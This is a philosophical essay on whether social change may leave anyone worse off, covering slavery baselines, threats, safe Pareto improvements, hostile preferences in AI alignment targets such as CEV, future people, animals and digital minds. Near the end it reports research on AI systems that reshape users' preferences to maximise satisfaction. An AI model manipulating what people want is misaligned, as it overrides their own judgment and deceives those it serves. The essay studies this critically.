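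Suppose that a slaveowner has 8 units of welfare and an enslaved person has 1. Abolition without compensation would leave the owner with 5 and the enslaved person with 7. If the present is the baseline, a rule that no one may be left worse off forbids this unless someone gives the owner 3 units. If those units had to come from the enslaved person, they would end up with 4 and would have bought their own freedom. Nobody would owe them anything for the years of slavery, because their welfare under slavery is the baseline.

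Britain compensated slaveowners when it abolished slavery in its territories in 1833. Meadowcroft thinks people might still judge this the least bad course if it avoided a conflict like the American Civil War. He also notes that the payments rewarded people for oppression and have remained an important source of inherited wealth. There is some case for compensation as a way to end slavery peacefully, but it is much harder to defend the idea that owners were entitled to it, or that people should have remained enslaved if the owners refused it.

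Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tries to correct the baseline by excluding, before any bargaining begins, whatever people have gained by making others worse off. He calls this condition the proviso. He rejects Buchanan's baseline, which is what people would get without cooperating, and Harsanyi's, which is what they would get if everyone carried out their threats. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that, under the proviso, I have made you worse off if your situation is worse than the one you could expect in my absence.

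Suppose the slaveowner and the enslaved person would each have 4 units if they had never met. Gauthier's baseline rules out slavery because it leaves the enslaved person with 1, and allows abolition without compensation because it leaves the owner with 5 and the formerly enslaved person with 7. The owner still falls from 8 to 5, but got the 8 by making the enslaved person worse off.

Gauthier's reason for this correction is partly practical. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post about the book, quotes his example of someone who seizes the products of another person's labour and then offers a deal. The victim replies, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." Gauthier argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable for this reason. Meadowcroft recounts a similar point Gauthier makes about slavery, that the slaves would leave if the owners took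 away the chains and the guards.

Buchanan replied that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative. On his account, the enslaved never had the option of living independently, because the master was nearby and ready to capture them. Every judgement about coercion does need a comparison, but Buchanan's test lets the master choose it by removing the alternatives.

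Gauthier's baseline has problems of its own. As Lehning explains, the proviso forbids making people worse off but doesn't require helping them. If Cem couldn't survive alone, his baseline would be close to zero, and a deal that gave him slightly more would pass. The proviso also lets people make others worse off if they must do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Someone upstream could dump waste that kills the fish downstream if disposing of it elsewhere would leave them worse off than they would be with no neighbours. Finally, nobody can calculate how each person alive today would have fared without centuries of conquest, and many of them would never have been born.

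In *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, Munger and Vanberg (2021) accept that Buchanan's critics raise a serious challenge, but argue that anyone who rejects the status quo as a starting point must provide another "measuring stick" for judging which arrangements are legitimate. Buchanan relied on agreement because he doubted that such a standard existed. Gauthier supplies one, but people who disagree with it would still need a way to settle the dispute.

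Meadowcroft proposes a less ambitious solution. He would add a right of exit to Buchanan's theory, so that people could leave any arrangement they found intolerable. Enslaved people could then leave without their owners' consent, and nobody would have to reconstruct history first. This avoids the main difficulty with Gauthier's baseline, but it only helps people who have somewhere to go, and nobody would if one set of rules governed the whole world.

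### Selling relief from a threat

Gauthier's objection to using threats as a baseline applies to the future as well as the past. Suppose that Ann can poison Cem's well, leaving her 1 unit worse off and him 4. This would change the present (5, 5, 5) to (4, 5, 1). She offers to leave the well alone if he gives her 3 units, which would lead to (8, 5, 2). Compared with a poisoned well, the deal is a Pareto improvement, because Ann gains 4 units and Cem gains 1. Compared with the present, Cem loses 3, and the deal counts as a gain for him only because Ann's threat has lowered what he would have without an agreement.

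In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. Comparing the outcome with the other person's absence is close to Gauthier's test, and it distinguishes threats from ordinary trade, which makes both sides better off than they would have been without each other.

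They argue that even a few executed threats could destroy much of the future's value. On some moral views, bad things count for more than good things, and some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce. Suppose that people use 99% of all resources for good things and 1% to carry out threats, and that each unit used for threats does 50 times as much harm as a unit used for good things does good. The total value is then 99 − 50 = 49, about half of what it would be without threats. If the harm is 99 times as great, the total is zero. If people use 40% of resources to carry out threats, the total falls to 60 − 40 = 20 even if good and bad count equally.

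The result can be worse on views that limit how much value good things can add. If bad things have no such limit, they may eventually outweigh the good. Some views count good and bad separately and limit both. If the limits are equally large, a rich future might reach both and have a total value of zero.

Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who make them. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. But they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably did this, or that it would last, and they admit that they haven't studied the problem in depth. Little public research exists, partly because publicity might make threats more likely. Their argument shows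 how much damage threats could do, but they don't estimate how likely people are to carry them out.

A society that guaranteed everyone their present welfare could stop Ann from poisoning the well, because that would push Cem below 5. However, if she knew when the society would set the baseline, she could poison the well the day before. Cem would then be guaranteed only 1. Gauthier's baseline would remove this incentive, as long as the society could find out what she had done.

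### Safe Pareto improvements

People in a conflict often disagree about what would happen without a deal, so they can't agree on what would count as an improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose a way to avoid this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement changes the terms of a conflict so that everyone does at least as well as they would have, however the original conflict would have gone.

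In their opening example, two countries want to annex the same oil-rich desert, and both fear the war that would follow if neither backed down. Each country lets a representative act for it. The countries may be able to agree on new instructions that limit the strategies the representatives consider and change how they value the outcomes. To do so, the countries don't have to predict who would have won the desert.

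*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this can work in a version of Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Each does best by daring while the other swerves, but if both dare, they crash. The players agree to choose between symbolic versions of these moves and commit in advance to what they will really do after each result.

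| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra welfare comes from another move, in which player 2 concedes, giving player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never do this in the original game, because swerving always gives a higher payoff. But the total of 8 is higher than the total from any other result, so both players can gain if player 1 shares it. If the symbolic result is "dare, swerve", player 2 really concedes and player 1 transfers 3 units to player 2, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both choose the symbolic "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of really crashing and a 7/12 chance of both swerving, which gives each an expected payoff of −2.

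The players could have agreed on a fixed result such as (4, 4), but a player who expected to get 5 by daring would refuse. The agreement in the table leaves neither player worse off, whichever of the four results they would have reached without it.

The agreement also keeps the players' incentives the same, because each new payoff is 2.5 more than half the old one. In both games, player 1 does better by daring only if the chance that player 2 swerves is above 5/6. If the players had reduced only the loss from a crash, from 9 to 2, this threshold would have dropped to 3/5. Daring would have become more attractive, and they might have crashed more often.

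A related idea, surrogate goals, deals with threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. Cem, for example, could commit to treating a threat against a worthless statue exactly as he would a threat against his well. If Ann threatens the statue instead and he refuses to pay, she smashes the statue and he keeps his water. She is no worse off if she has the same chance of being paid and attacking the statue takes no more money or effort than attacking the well.

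These methods depend on people behaving in the new game as they would have in the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this as a formal assumption about games that have the same structure and contain no move that is always worse than another. The assumption is reasonable for players who look only at payoffs. But real people might take a symbolic dare less seriously than a real one and choose it more often. The agreement could then lead to more crashes and leave them worse off.

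*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead has each party submit a program to bargain for it. The programs first work out what they would have done by default. If the result is inefficient, they replace it with one that is better for both parties. Each party must still believe that the other hasn't made its default demands more aggressive now that failing to agree does less harm.

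Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that without side payments, a two-player game has no safe improvement of the kind in the table if the players might already reach two different efficient results. Each efficient result has to keep its payoffs. If a formula multiplies each player's payoffs by one number and adds another, and it leaves two different payoffs unchanged, then it leaves all of them unchanged. In ordinary Chicken, where player 2 can't concede, "dare, swerve" and "swerve, dare" are both efficient, so the players can't use this method even to soften a crash.

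In some games, the players can make a safe improvement only if one of them promises to destroy part of their own gain, because keeping it would change the incentives. Payments between players make safe improvements possible more often, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that such payments helped substantially in randomly generated games. Players can do even better by selling an outsider a contract whose payout depends on the result. Such a deal exists in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary. But if an agreement included everyone in the world, no outsider would be left to buy the contract.

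In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni counts it as an advantage that these methods can reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring people to agree on what is fair. This makes them easier for a powerful party to accept, but it also means they don't correct an unjust starting point. Cem saves his well, but if he would have given in to Ann's threat, he still pays her.

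DiGiovanni, who is mainly concerned with conflict between AI systems, also warns that these methods may go unused even where they would help everyone. AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might first make binding commitments that rule the methods out, or might weaken the other side's incentive to agree. A safe improvement therefore has to be available before the parties commit to their demands.

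## Who counts as everyone, and which objections can block a change?

Under the no-worse-off rule, anyone who would lose from a change can veto it. Among three people, only Cem could veto M. The world has about 8 billion people, so if one in a million would lose from a change, 8,000 people could veto it.

Compensation reduces the number of people who object, but it has to satisfy nearly everyone. If a change would harm 1% of the world, or 80 million people, and all but one in 10,000 of them would accept a payment, 8,000 people would still object.

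Some people may refuse to accept a change, whatever payment they are offered. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, a world of 8 billion people would contain eight such people on average. The chance that it contained none would be (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power of 8 billion, or about 0.03%. For an even chance of no refusals, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. Real objections cluster because people who share a religion or a livelihood tend to object to the same things. Some changes may therefore meet no objection, but a change that meets one will probably meet thousands.

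A society also has to decide whether losses or objections can block a change. If objections can, people who would gain from a change can hold out for more. Suppose a change would produce 100 units of gain, and two people each refuse to agree for less than 60. The change fails, although both could have gained. If losses are what count instead, somebody has to judge who would really lose, and people may reject that judgment about themselves.

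### What "almost everyone" concedes

Drexler requires only that (almost) everyone is better off and (almost) no one is worse off, so a few remaining objectors can't veto a change. He doesn't explain the "almost", but his remarks about status and power suggest a reason. Someone who mainly wants to dominate their neighbours will be worse off in any future where those neighbours are secure, however rich everyone becomes.

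The word only slightly weakens his own argument. He wants to show that a wide range of actors have reason to cooperate, and they can cooperate without the last 8,000 people. The word matters more in a rule about what a society may do to its members. If the rule protects only 99.9999% of people, the society is allowed to take everything the other 8,000 own and share it among the rest.

The society could instead limit the size of the losses, for example by letting no one lose more than 1% of their welfare. That would protect the 8,000 from ruin. But the society would then have to decide how much gain to others justifies a 1% loss, which is the kind of weighing the no-worse-off rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Alternatively, it could keep the floor for everyone but ignore certain kinds of preference when deciding who has fallen below it.

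### Two readers and one book

In 1970, Amartya Sen published a proof that respect for unanimous preferences can conflict with even a small amount of personal liberty. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, usually called Prude and Lewd.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

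Prude would rather read the book himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would like to read it, but he enjoys the thought of Prude reading it even more.

Suppose each man may decide whether he himself reads the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it". Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men prefer that Prude reads it than that Lewd does, so "Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it", which completes a cycle. Sen showed that any method of ranking options that respects unanimity and gives at least two people control over one private matter each will produce such cycles for some sets of preferences.

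The no-worse-off rule avoids the cycle because it compares each option only with a baseline, but it can produce an illiberal result. If nobody has read the book so far, Prude can stop Lewd from ever reading it, because that would leave Prude worse off by his own preferences. If Lewd is already entitled to the book, the rule allows the two men to agree that Prude will read it instead. That agreement is easier to defend than the veto. It is odd but not very troubling, since it resembles the moral trades that Ord describes.

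### Which preferences should count?

Armstrong faced this question when he considered how to combine a whole population's preferences. Many people care about what others do or experience, and adding up all their preferences might give a majority too much power. As alternatives, he mentions ignoring all preferences about other people or removing only the hostile ones.

| Preference | Count everything | Count only preferences about one's own life | Remove hostile preferences |
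|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd wants to read the book | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Prude wants to protect Lewd from it | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
| Someone wants strangers to have basic rights | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
| A victim wants retribution against an attacker | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
| Someone wants wrongdoers to suffer for the sake of abstract justice | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |

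Counting only preferences about one's own life resolves Sen's example. Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't, so Lewd reads it whatever the starting point. But as Armstrong points out, this rule would discard most preferences about social and cultural systems, including the wish to see other people free from oppression. It would leave Victoria and Paul nothing to trade, since neither animal suffering nor distant poverty is part of their own lives.

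Removing only hostile preferences keeps these concerns, but it may not help Lewd. If Prude believes that the book would corrupt Lewd, his objection isn't hostile, so he keeps his veto. The remedy therefore excludes objections from people who want others to suffer, but still lets people control others for the others' own good. Armstrong thinks the remedy might win majority support in a negotiation, because people often care more about their own desires than about controlling others. That seems likely for most people, but a single person who cares more about control could still veto a change.

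Even hostility is hard to identify. Armstrong asks what clearly separates a wish for higher status from a wish that others have lower status. The formula for status used earlier shows the difficulty. A person with resources *r*, whose neighbour has *s*, has welfare of

> log *r* + *β* log(*r*/*s*) = (1 + *β*) log *r* − *β* log *s*.

The left side describes someone who wants to be comfortable and to be ahead of a neighbour. The last term on the right is a wish that the neighbour have less. If a society deletes that term as hostile, it treats the person as wanting only more resources for themselves, and they can no longer veto a change that lets the neighbour catch up.

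A society might try to distinguish a concern for rank from hostility by asking people about changes that don't affect their rank. Suppose Ann already has far more than Cem, and Cem loses half of what he has. Ann gains nothing if she cares only about her rank, but she is pleased if she is hostile to him. The test fails if Ann wants to be as far ahead as possible, because Cem's loss widens the gap and so pleases her even if she isn't hostile to him. People who knew which answer would preserve their veto would also have a reason to give it, whether or not it was true.

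### Hostile majorities

Hostile preferences are also a problem for the welfare-maximising rule and for voting. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Thomas Cederborg, who studies proposals for what a very powerful AI should aim at, considers an AI that carries out whichever option would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the other 49% suffered as much as possible. That option would win every vote by 51 to 49, though its supporters barely care about it.

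In ordinary politics, a narrow majority that tried this would risk a civil war, so people with such a weak preference wouldn't bother. Cederborg argues that a powerful enough AI would remove that risk. People's intuitions about voting may therefore be unreliable here, because they formed them where oppression is dangerous for the oppressors.

Adding up welfare does better in this case. If each member of the majority gains 0.01 units and each member of the minority loses 1, then among every 100 people the total gain is 0.51 and the total loss is 49. But this protection weakens as the minority shrinks. Once there are more than 100 hostile people for each victim, their combined gains exceed the victim's loss. The no-worse-off rule forbids the cruelty however many people would enjoy it. Removing hostile preferences before adding up welfare would also prevent it in this example.

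The choice of scale can even give control to one person. Cederborg considers an AI that rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of spread, and then adds them up. One person, Bob, gives one option a score of 1 and every other option a score of 0. If there are *N* options, his scores have a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*, so rescaling them to a variance of 1 puts his favourite about √*N* points above all the others. For someone whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best and worst options are only about 3.5 points apart after the same rescaling.

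With 10²² options, Bob gains 10¹¹ points from his favourite, while 8 billion ordinary people can lose at most about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ points between them. Bob wins even if everyone else considers his favourite the worst possible outcome. There could easily be this many options, since they include every design for a successor AI. Armstrong's mean-max scale avoids this problem by giving Bob's favourite a score of 1 and everything else almost 0, so he would have no more influence than anyone else.

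### What happens if a random person would decide?

People can also protect minorities by making sure no majority is certain of winning. In one version of CEV, each person has a delegate who negotiates as though one randomly drawn vote will settle the matter, although no vote is actually drawn. The 51% would then abandon their plan, because they would have to allow for a 49% chance that the other side decides and ignores everything they want.

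*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), an earlier post by Cederborg, shows that this baseline gives leverage to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. In his example, a tiny group of fanatics would hurt everyone else as much as possible if they could decide. Everyone else would therefore give up a great deal to avoid the small chance that the fanatics get to decide.

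Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV, accepted the criticism and illustrated it with numbers in a note that a commenter quotes under Cederborg's post. Suppose 1% of people are hostile. An ordinary decider would bring about the best outcome, worth 1 to an ordinary person, and a hostile decider would bring about the worst, worth −100. Without a deal, an ordinary person expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. A deal that gave the hostile group all the world's resources, for uses that were harmless but worthless to everyone else, would be worth 0 to ordinary people, so they should accept it.

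More generally, if a share *h* of people are hostile and the worst outcome is *L* times as bad as the best is good, the hostile group can take everything when

> *h* > 1/(1 + *L*).

If *L* is a million, 8,000 people out of 8 billion are enough. The group can also insist on some of the cruelty it wants. If *h* is 1% and *L* is 10,000, an ordinary person's expected outcome without a deal is about −99, so they should agree to any certain punishment less bad than that. People who want to do more harm therefore get more power, while most people would want a fair procedure to do the opposite.

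A commenter on the same post doubts that this would matter, because true fanatics are rare and, the commenter guesses, nobody would still want others to suffer forever after careful reflection. Minds designed for happiness might also be able to feel about as much joy as suffering. In that case *L* would be close to 1, and the hostile group would need about half the population to take everything. These doubts about the size of the danger are reasonable, but rarity gives little protection when *L* is large, and a society has little reason to choose a baseline that rewards cruelty at all. Yudkowsky considered the problem more than sufficient reason to reject this baseline.

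### Can two people block everything?

A guaranteed minimum for everyone would remove the fanatics' threat. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), a researcher who writes as Davidad argues that plans for using very powerful AI should come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". He would search for a Nash bargaining solution, the available deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the no-agreement outcome. He first said that if there were no agreement, a randomly chosen person would decide. He later clarified that this person could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligent AI, so they couldn't choose to hurt heretics.

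Cederborg replied that requiring a Pareto improvement may leave no options. Suppose Gregg believes that any powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a world run by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world with no powerful AI, whatever else it offers. Dave, whom Gregg considers a heretic, objects to punishment. An AI that punishes Dave leaves him worse off, and one that spares him leaves Gregg worse off. In his 2025 post, Cederborg concludes that for a large group of people, no possible action by a powerful AI would be a Pareto improvement.

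Another participant in the discussion answered with an example. Nine heretics and one fanatic each have one cake, and a machine can make 20 more. All ten want more cake, but the fanatic loses as much from each new cake a heretic gets as he gains from one of his own. If he gets 11 new cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 units and each heretic gains 1. Everyone is better off, but the fanatic gets more than half of the new cakes because of his hostility.

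This works because the fanatic would accept compensation for setting the hostility aside. Cederborg's argument requires only one person whose hostility no compensation could offset, and one person who objects to being its target. The other participant thought such people might change their minds on reflection, or a deal might avoid their specific objections. He or she put the chance that they would rule out every Pareto improvement at about 20%.

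Nobody can settle that number, but one objector is enough to block a change, and a population of 8 billion may well contain someone like Gregg. This supports Cederborg, but his conclusion that the rule would then be incoherent is too strong if the baseline is the present, because a society can always leave things as they are. It could not, however, make any change that affected both men in this way. Worldwide, the no-worse-off rule therefore seems workable only if it ignores some preferences or tolerates some losses.

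Cederborg's own remedy, in his 2023 post, is to give people some control over preferences that refer to them. A preference about Dave would count only if it expressed concern for Dave's wellbeing or if Dave would approve of counting it. Gregg's demand for punishment meets neither condition, so it gives him no veto or bargaining power. Ann's wish to stay ahead of Cem would also be excluded if Cem wouldn't approve of counting it, whether she is ambitious or spiteful.

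However, a victim's wish for retribution would also be excluded unless the attacker approved, and Prude's wish to protect Lewd could count as concern. Dropping the exception for concern would free Lewd from Prude's objection, but then strangers could not speak up for people who cannot approve of anything, such as infants.

### People who don't exist yet

A rule that no *person* may be worse off does little to protect people whose existence depends on the choice. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem and explained it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If your parents had conceived a month later, their child would have come from a different egg and sperm and been someone else. Broome's worry about climate policy is the same problem on a larger scale, since a century or two of a different policy may replace the entire population that would otherwise have existed.

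Suppose a generation can conserve its resources or use them up. The same number of people will be alive two centuries later either way, but no one who exists under one policy would have existed under the other.

| Policy | Welfare of each person now | Welfare of each person in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 5 | 8 |
| Deplete | 6 | 5 |

The people born after depletion have lives worth living and would never have existed under conservation, so they can't complain that depletion left them worse off. Each member of the present generation gains 1 unit from depletion. The no-worse-off rule therefore permits a move from conservation to depletion, if we apply it only to people who exist in both cases. A society that added up everyone's welfare would conserve, because 5 + 8 is more than 6 + 5.

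A person who doesn't exist in the baseline has no obvious level of welfare there. A society could set the welfare of people who never exist at 0. Then everyone born after depletion would count as gaining 5, but everyone who would have been born under conservation would count as losing 8. Almost any change in policy prevents the birth of someone who would have had a good life, so the rule would forbid almost every change, including those that made later generations much better off.

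A society could instead compare how well off people in a given period would be under each policy, whether or not they are the same people. Economists do this when they report that a carbon tax would benefit every generation. Depletion lowers the welfare of people alive in 200 years from 8 to 5, so the rule would forbid it. This seems the most practical fix, but it gives up the idea that a change is wrong because a particular person could complain about it.

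Even without this repair, the rule protects children who are already alive, and it could forbid creating people whose lives are so bad that they would be better off not existing. It also protects future people if people alive today care about them, since depletion makes a parent who dreads a ruined world worse off. But this last protection is lost if society counts only people's preferences about their own lives.

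### Animals

Farm animals raise the same problem over a shorter period. Suppose farmers could replace a fast-growing breed of chicken that suffers a great deal with a slower-growing, healthier one. The healthier chickens would be different animals, so no individual chicken would gain from the switch, while people would pay more for meat. If the rule counts only individuals who exist either way, it forbids the switch unless somebody compensates the people who lose. Someone who cares about chickens might gain enough from the switch to pay that compensation, but the rule would then allow the switch because of that person's preferences, not because of the chickens' suffering.

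For animals that already exist, the effect of a rule that no one be made worse off depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the present, a caged hen is guaranteed only a life no worse than the one she has now, and her owner can veto her release, much as slaveowners could have vetoed abolition. Shulman and Bostrom describe widespread and horrific abuses in the current treatment of animals, and they want a lasting arrangement to protect animals as well as humans.

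If the no-worse-off rule protected every animal, even small changes would become difficult. Under that rule, a farmer couldn't plough a field if doing so left even one insect with interests worse off. Animals also can't accept compensation in advance, so someone would have to decide for them what made up for a loss. The welfare-maximising rule could raise a different problem. Shulman and Bostrom note that if the capacity for welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind, insects may already have far more of that capacity in total than humans do. The rule would then give most weight to insects.

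### Digital minds

A society can also choose how many new minds to create and what they will want. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the philosopher Jan Narveson's person-affecting view that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version, nobody has a duty to create digital minds, however good their lives would be, and there is a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. This is close to the no-worse-off rule applied to those alive today.

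Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strict version also implies that people have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most would reject. They suggest that milder versions, such as one that gives existing people extra weight, may appeal to more people. They also discuss views on which creating miserable minds is a serious wrong, even if nobody has a duty to create happy ones.

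Once digital minds exist, the question of whether to create them no longer matters, and they would have the same claim as anyone else not to be made worse off. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If so, a company that routinely deleted old minds to make room for newer ones would violate the no-worse-off rule each time it deleted a mind whose life was worth continuing.

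If a digital mind makes a million copies of itself, it may gain a million votes and add a million lives to total welfare, but it gains no extra power to block a change under the Pareto rule, where one veto is enough. The copies do increase the resources needed to keep everyone above the floor. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or just another instance of the original, so even the number of people to protect could be in dispute.

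Someone who wanted to prevent a change could also easily manufacture a veto by creating a mind that would lose from it, perhaps one with Gregg's inflexible views. A society could avoid this by giving vetoes only to those who existed when it adopted the rule, but then it could treat every later mind as it liked.

Designers could also create minds that almost never object. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist. Almost any change would leave it fully satisfied, so even a million such minds would add no practical constraint. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to design new minds so precisely that they consent to privileges for humans, and suggest considering how people would react to a proposal to shape children the same way. Parents already teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to engineering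 that respect into them before birth. If a society engineered digital minds to accept its rules, their lack of objections would be poor evidence that the rules treated them fairly.

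## Should today's values be the measure of later change?

Everyone's preferences change as they grow up, learn new facts and get used to new circumstances. Engineering minds to accept a society's rules is an extreme case of this. To judge whether a change would leave people worse off, a society therefore has to choose between the preferences they hold now and those they would hold afterwards.

Suppose that in a possible future, F, Ann, Ben and Cem would want different things from what they want today. F scores (4, 6, 5) by their present preferences and (12, 12, 12) by the preferences they would have in F. To compare F with the present by the later preferences, the society also has to know how they would score the present if they lived in F. The last two rows of the table show two possibilities.

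| Preferences used | Present | F | Welfare-maximising rule | No-worse-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's, for both | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 6, 5 | Tie, 15 each | Forbids F: Ann loses 1 |
| Those people have in each situation | 5, 5, 5 | 12, 12, 12 | F, by 36 to 15 | Allows F |
| Later ones, for both, if people in F would give the present 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 12, 12, 12 | F, by 36 to 9 | Allows F |
| Later ones, for both, if people in F would give the present 13 | 13, 13, 13 | 12, 12, 12 | Present, by 39 to 36 | Forbids F |

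If we judge each situation by the preferences people have in it, we should choose F, because everyone there would be more satisfied than anyone is now. That holds even if the last row is correct and people in F would rather have stayed as they were. Of the three people today, only Ben wants to go there.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a starker case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which studies AI systems that can change what their users want. By a person's original preferences, leaving them alone is worth 5 and influencing them is worth 0. By the changed preferences, the values are 25 and 20. Both sets of preferences favour leaving the person alone, but a system that maximises satisfaction as it arises will keep influencing them, because influencing someone with the changed preferences yields 20, while leaving someone with the original preferences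 alone yields only 5.

### Is it a bias to favour today's values?

Someone who judges everything by today's preferences will tend to find that today's values are about right. This looks like status quo bias, the mistake that the reversal test was designed to detect. Bostrom and Ord define this bias as wrongly judging one option better than another because it is the existing one. They cite, among other evidence, a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred what they had, and under 6% wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58% preferred their own service and under 6% wanted the more reliable one.

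The test relies on a point about probability. A quantity such as average intelligence could take many levels, and at only a few of them would a small move in either direction make things worse. It would be a coincidence if the present level were one of these. Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that someone who opposes both an increase and a decrease might give:

- Evolution may already have found the best level.
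- The change may cost more than it is worth, as switching to metric units might for the United States.
- The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains.
- The benefits may go only to people who would not otherwise exist, or who would have changed so much that they were no longer the same people.

They argue that none of these justifies opposing a safe way to raise intelligence, though they accept that such explanations sometimes succeed. They also say the test is less decisive for large changes and deals only with consequences, not with any duties or rights that a change might violate.

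Their double reversal test takes account of all four explanations. In the test, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and doctors can offset the damage with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise then, there is a strong initial case that it would have been good to raise it without the poison.

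When the simpler test is applied to values, its result has an explanation that isn't available for intelligence. Suppose Ann divides her life between liberty and comfort, giving a share *L* to liberty, and her satisfaction is 0.6 log *L* + 0.4 log (1 − *L*). She does best with *L* = 0.6. If her weight on liberty rose to 0.7 or fell to 0.5, she would choose a share of 0.7 or 0.5. Both are worse than 0.6 by her present values, because she is judging the change by the values that would change.

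This answers Bostrom and Ord's challenge, but if Ann had started with a weight of 0.7, she could have said the same about 0.7. The answer explains why people who hold a set of values would favour keeping it. It doesn't show that those values are better than others or give people with different values a reason to agree.

### Beings designed to enjoy servitude

In the 2019 thread, the commenter first tried the reversal heuristic on house elves, the willing servants in the Harry Potter stories, asking whether anyone should change them if someone kind had created them to enjoy their work and be unable to understand freedom. The commenter also asked whether people should become beings who enjoy sacrificing themselves for the greater good, and whether unconscious robots should raise children by granting every wish they detected, so that no culture shaped the children's values.

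Armstrong replied that we might not want to change such servants but could still prefer that they had never existed. Someone who follows this advice leaves the servants alone if they already exist and doesn't create them if they don't, which preserves the status quo in both cases. A reasonable explanation, close to the last of Bostrom and Ord's four, is that changing existing servants frustrates their wishes, while servants who never exist have no wishes to frustrate.

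The thread under *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* also discusses a harder case, in which a wizard brainwashes a free person into becoming a willing slave. Most people would want to restore the victim's desire for freedom, even against the victim's present wishes. One participant replied that the victim, unlike a servant created from nothing, had earlier preferences about their own future, and that changing them back would partly satisfy those preferences. Another answered that people also have preferences about their descendants and other sentient beings, and asked why those should count for less. If every servant's preferences count equally, someone could also create so many willing servants that their preferences outweigh those of everyone who objected to creating them.

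The double reversal test doesn't support making people more servile. Suppose a pollutant makes everyone slightly more rebellious, and a permanent treatment offsets it by making them more docile. When the pollutant starts to disappear, most people would probably want to reverse the treatment, although they would have kept the extra intelligence in the test's original example. But if they wait until the pollutant has gone, they will be deciding as docile people and may see no reason to reverse it. Cleverer people can still judge whether they are better off for being cleverer, whereas people whose values have changed will judge the change by their new values.

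Armstrong's main defence of today's values was that changing them is a loss from our present perspective. That is often the case, but not by definition. Ben's values change in F, but he still gains a unit by his present preferences. Judging by today's preferences can even require changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI system that served only his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there long after he had stopped wanting it.

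### Does a strange future deserve a penalty?

Armstrong's other safeguard was his automatic penalty for morally strange futures. He thinks ancient China is further from us morally than *Star Wars* is, so strangeness in his sense has little to do with time or technology. The penalty would lead a society to prefer unconscious robots to willing slaves, and meat grown in vats to animals that want to be eaten. He admits it overrides people's preferences to some extent, since the person whose values he is working out may not share it. But he means it mainly for cases where people's other preferences are weak or don't cover the case.

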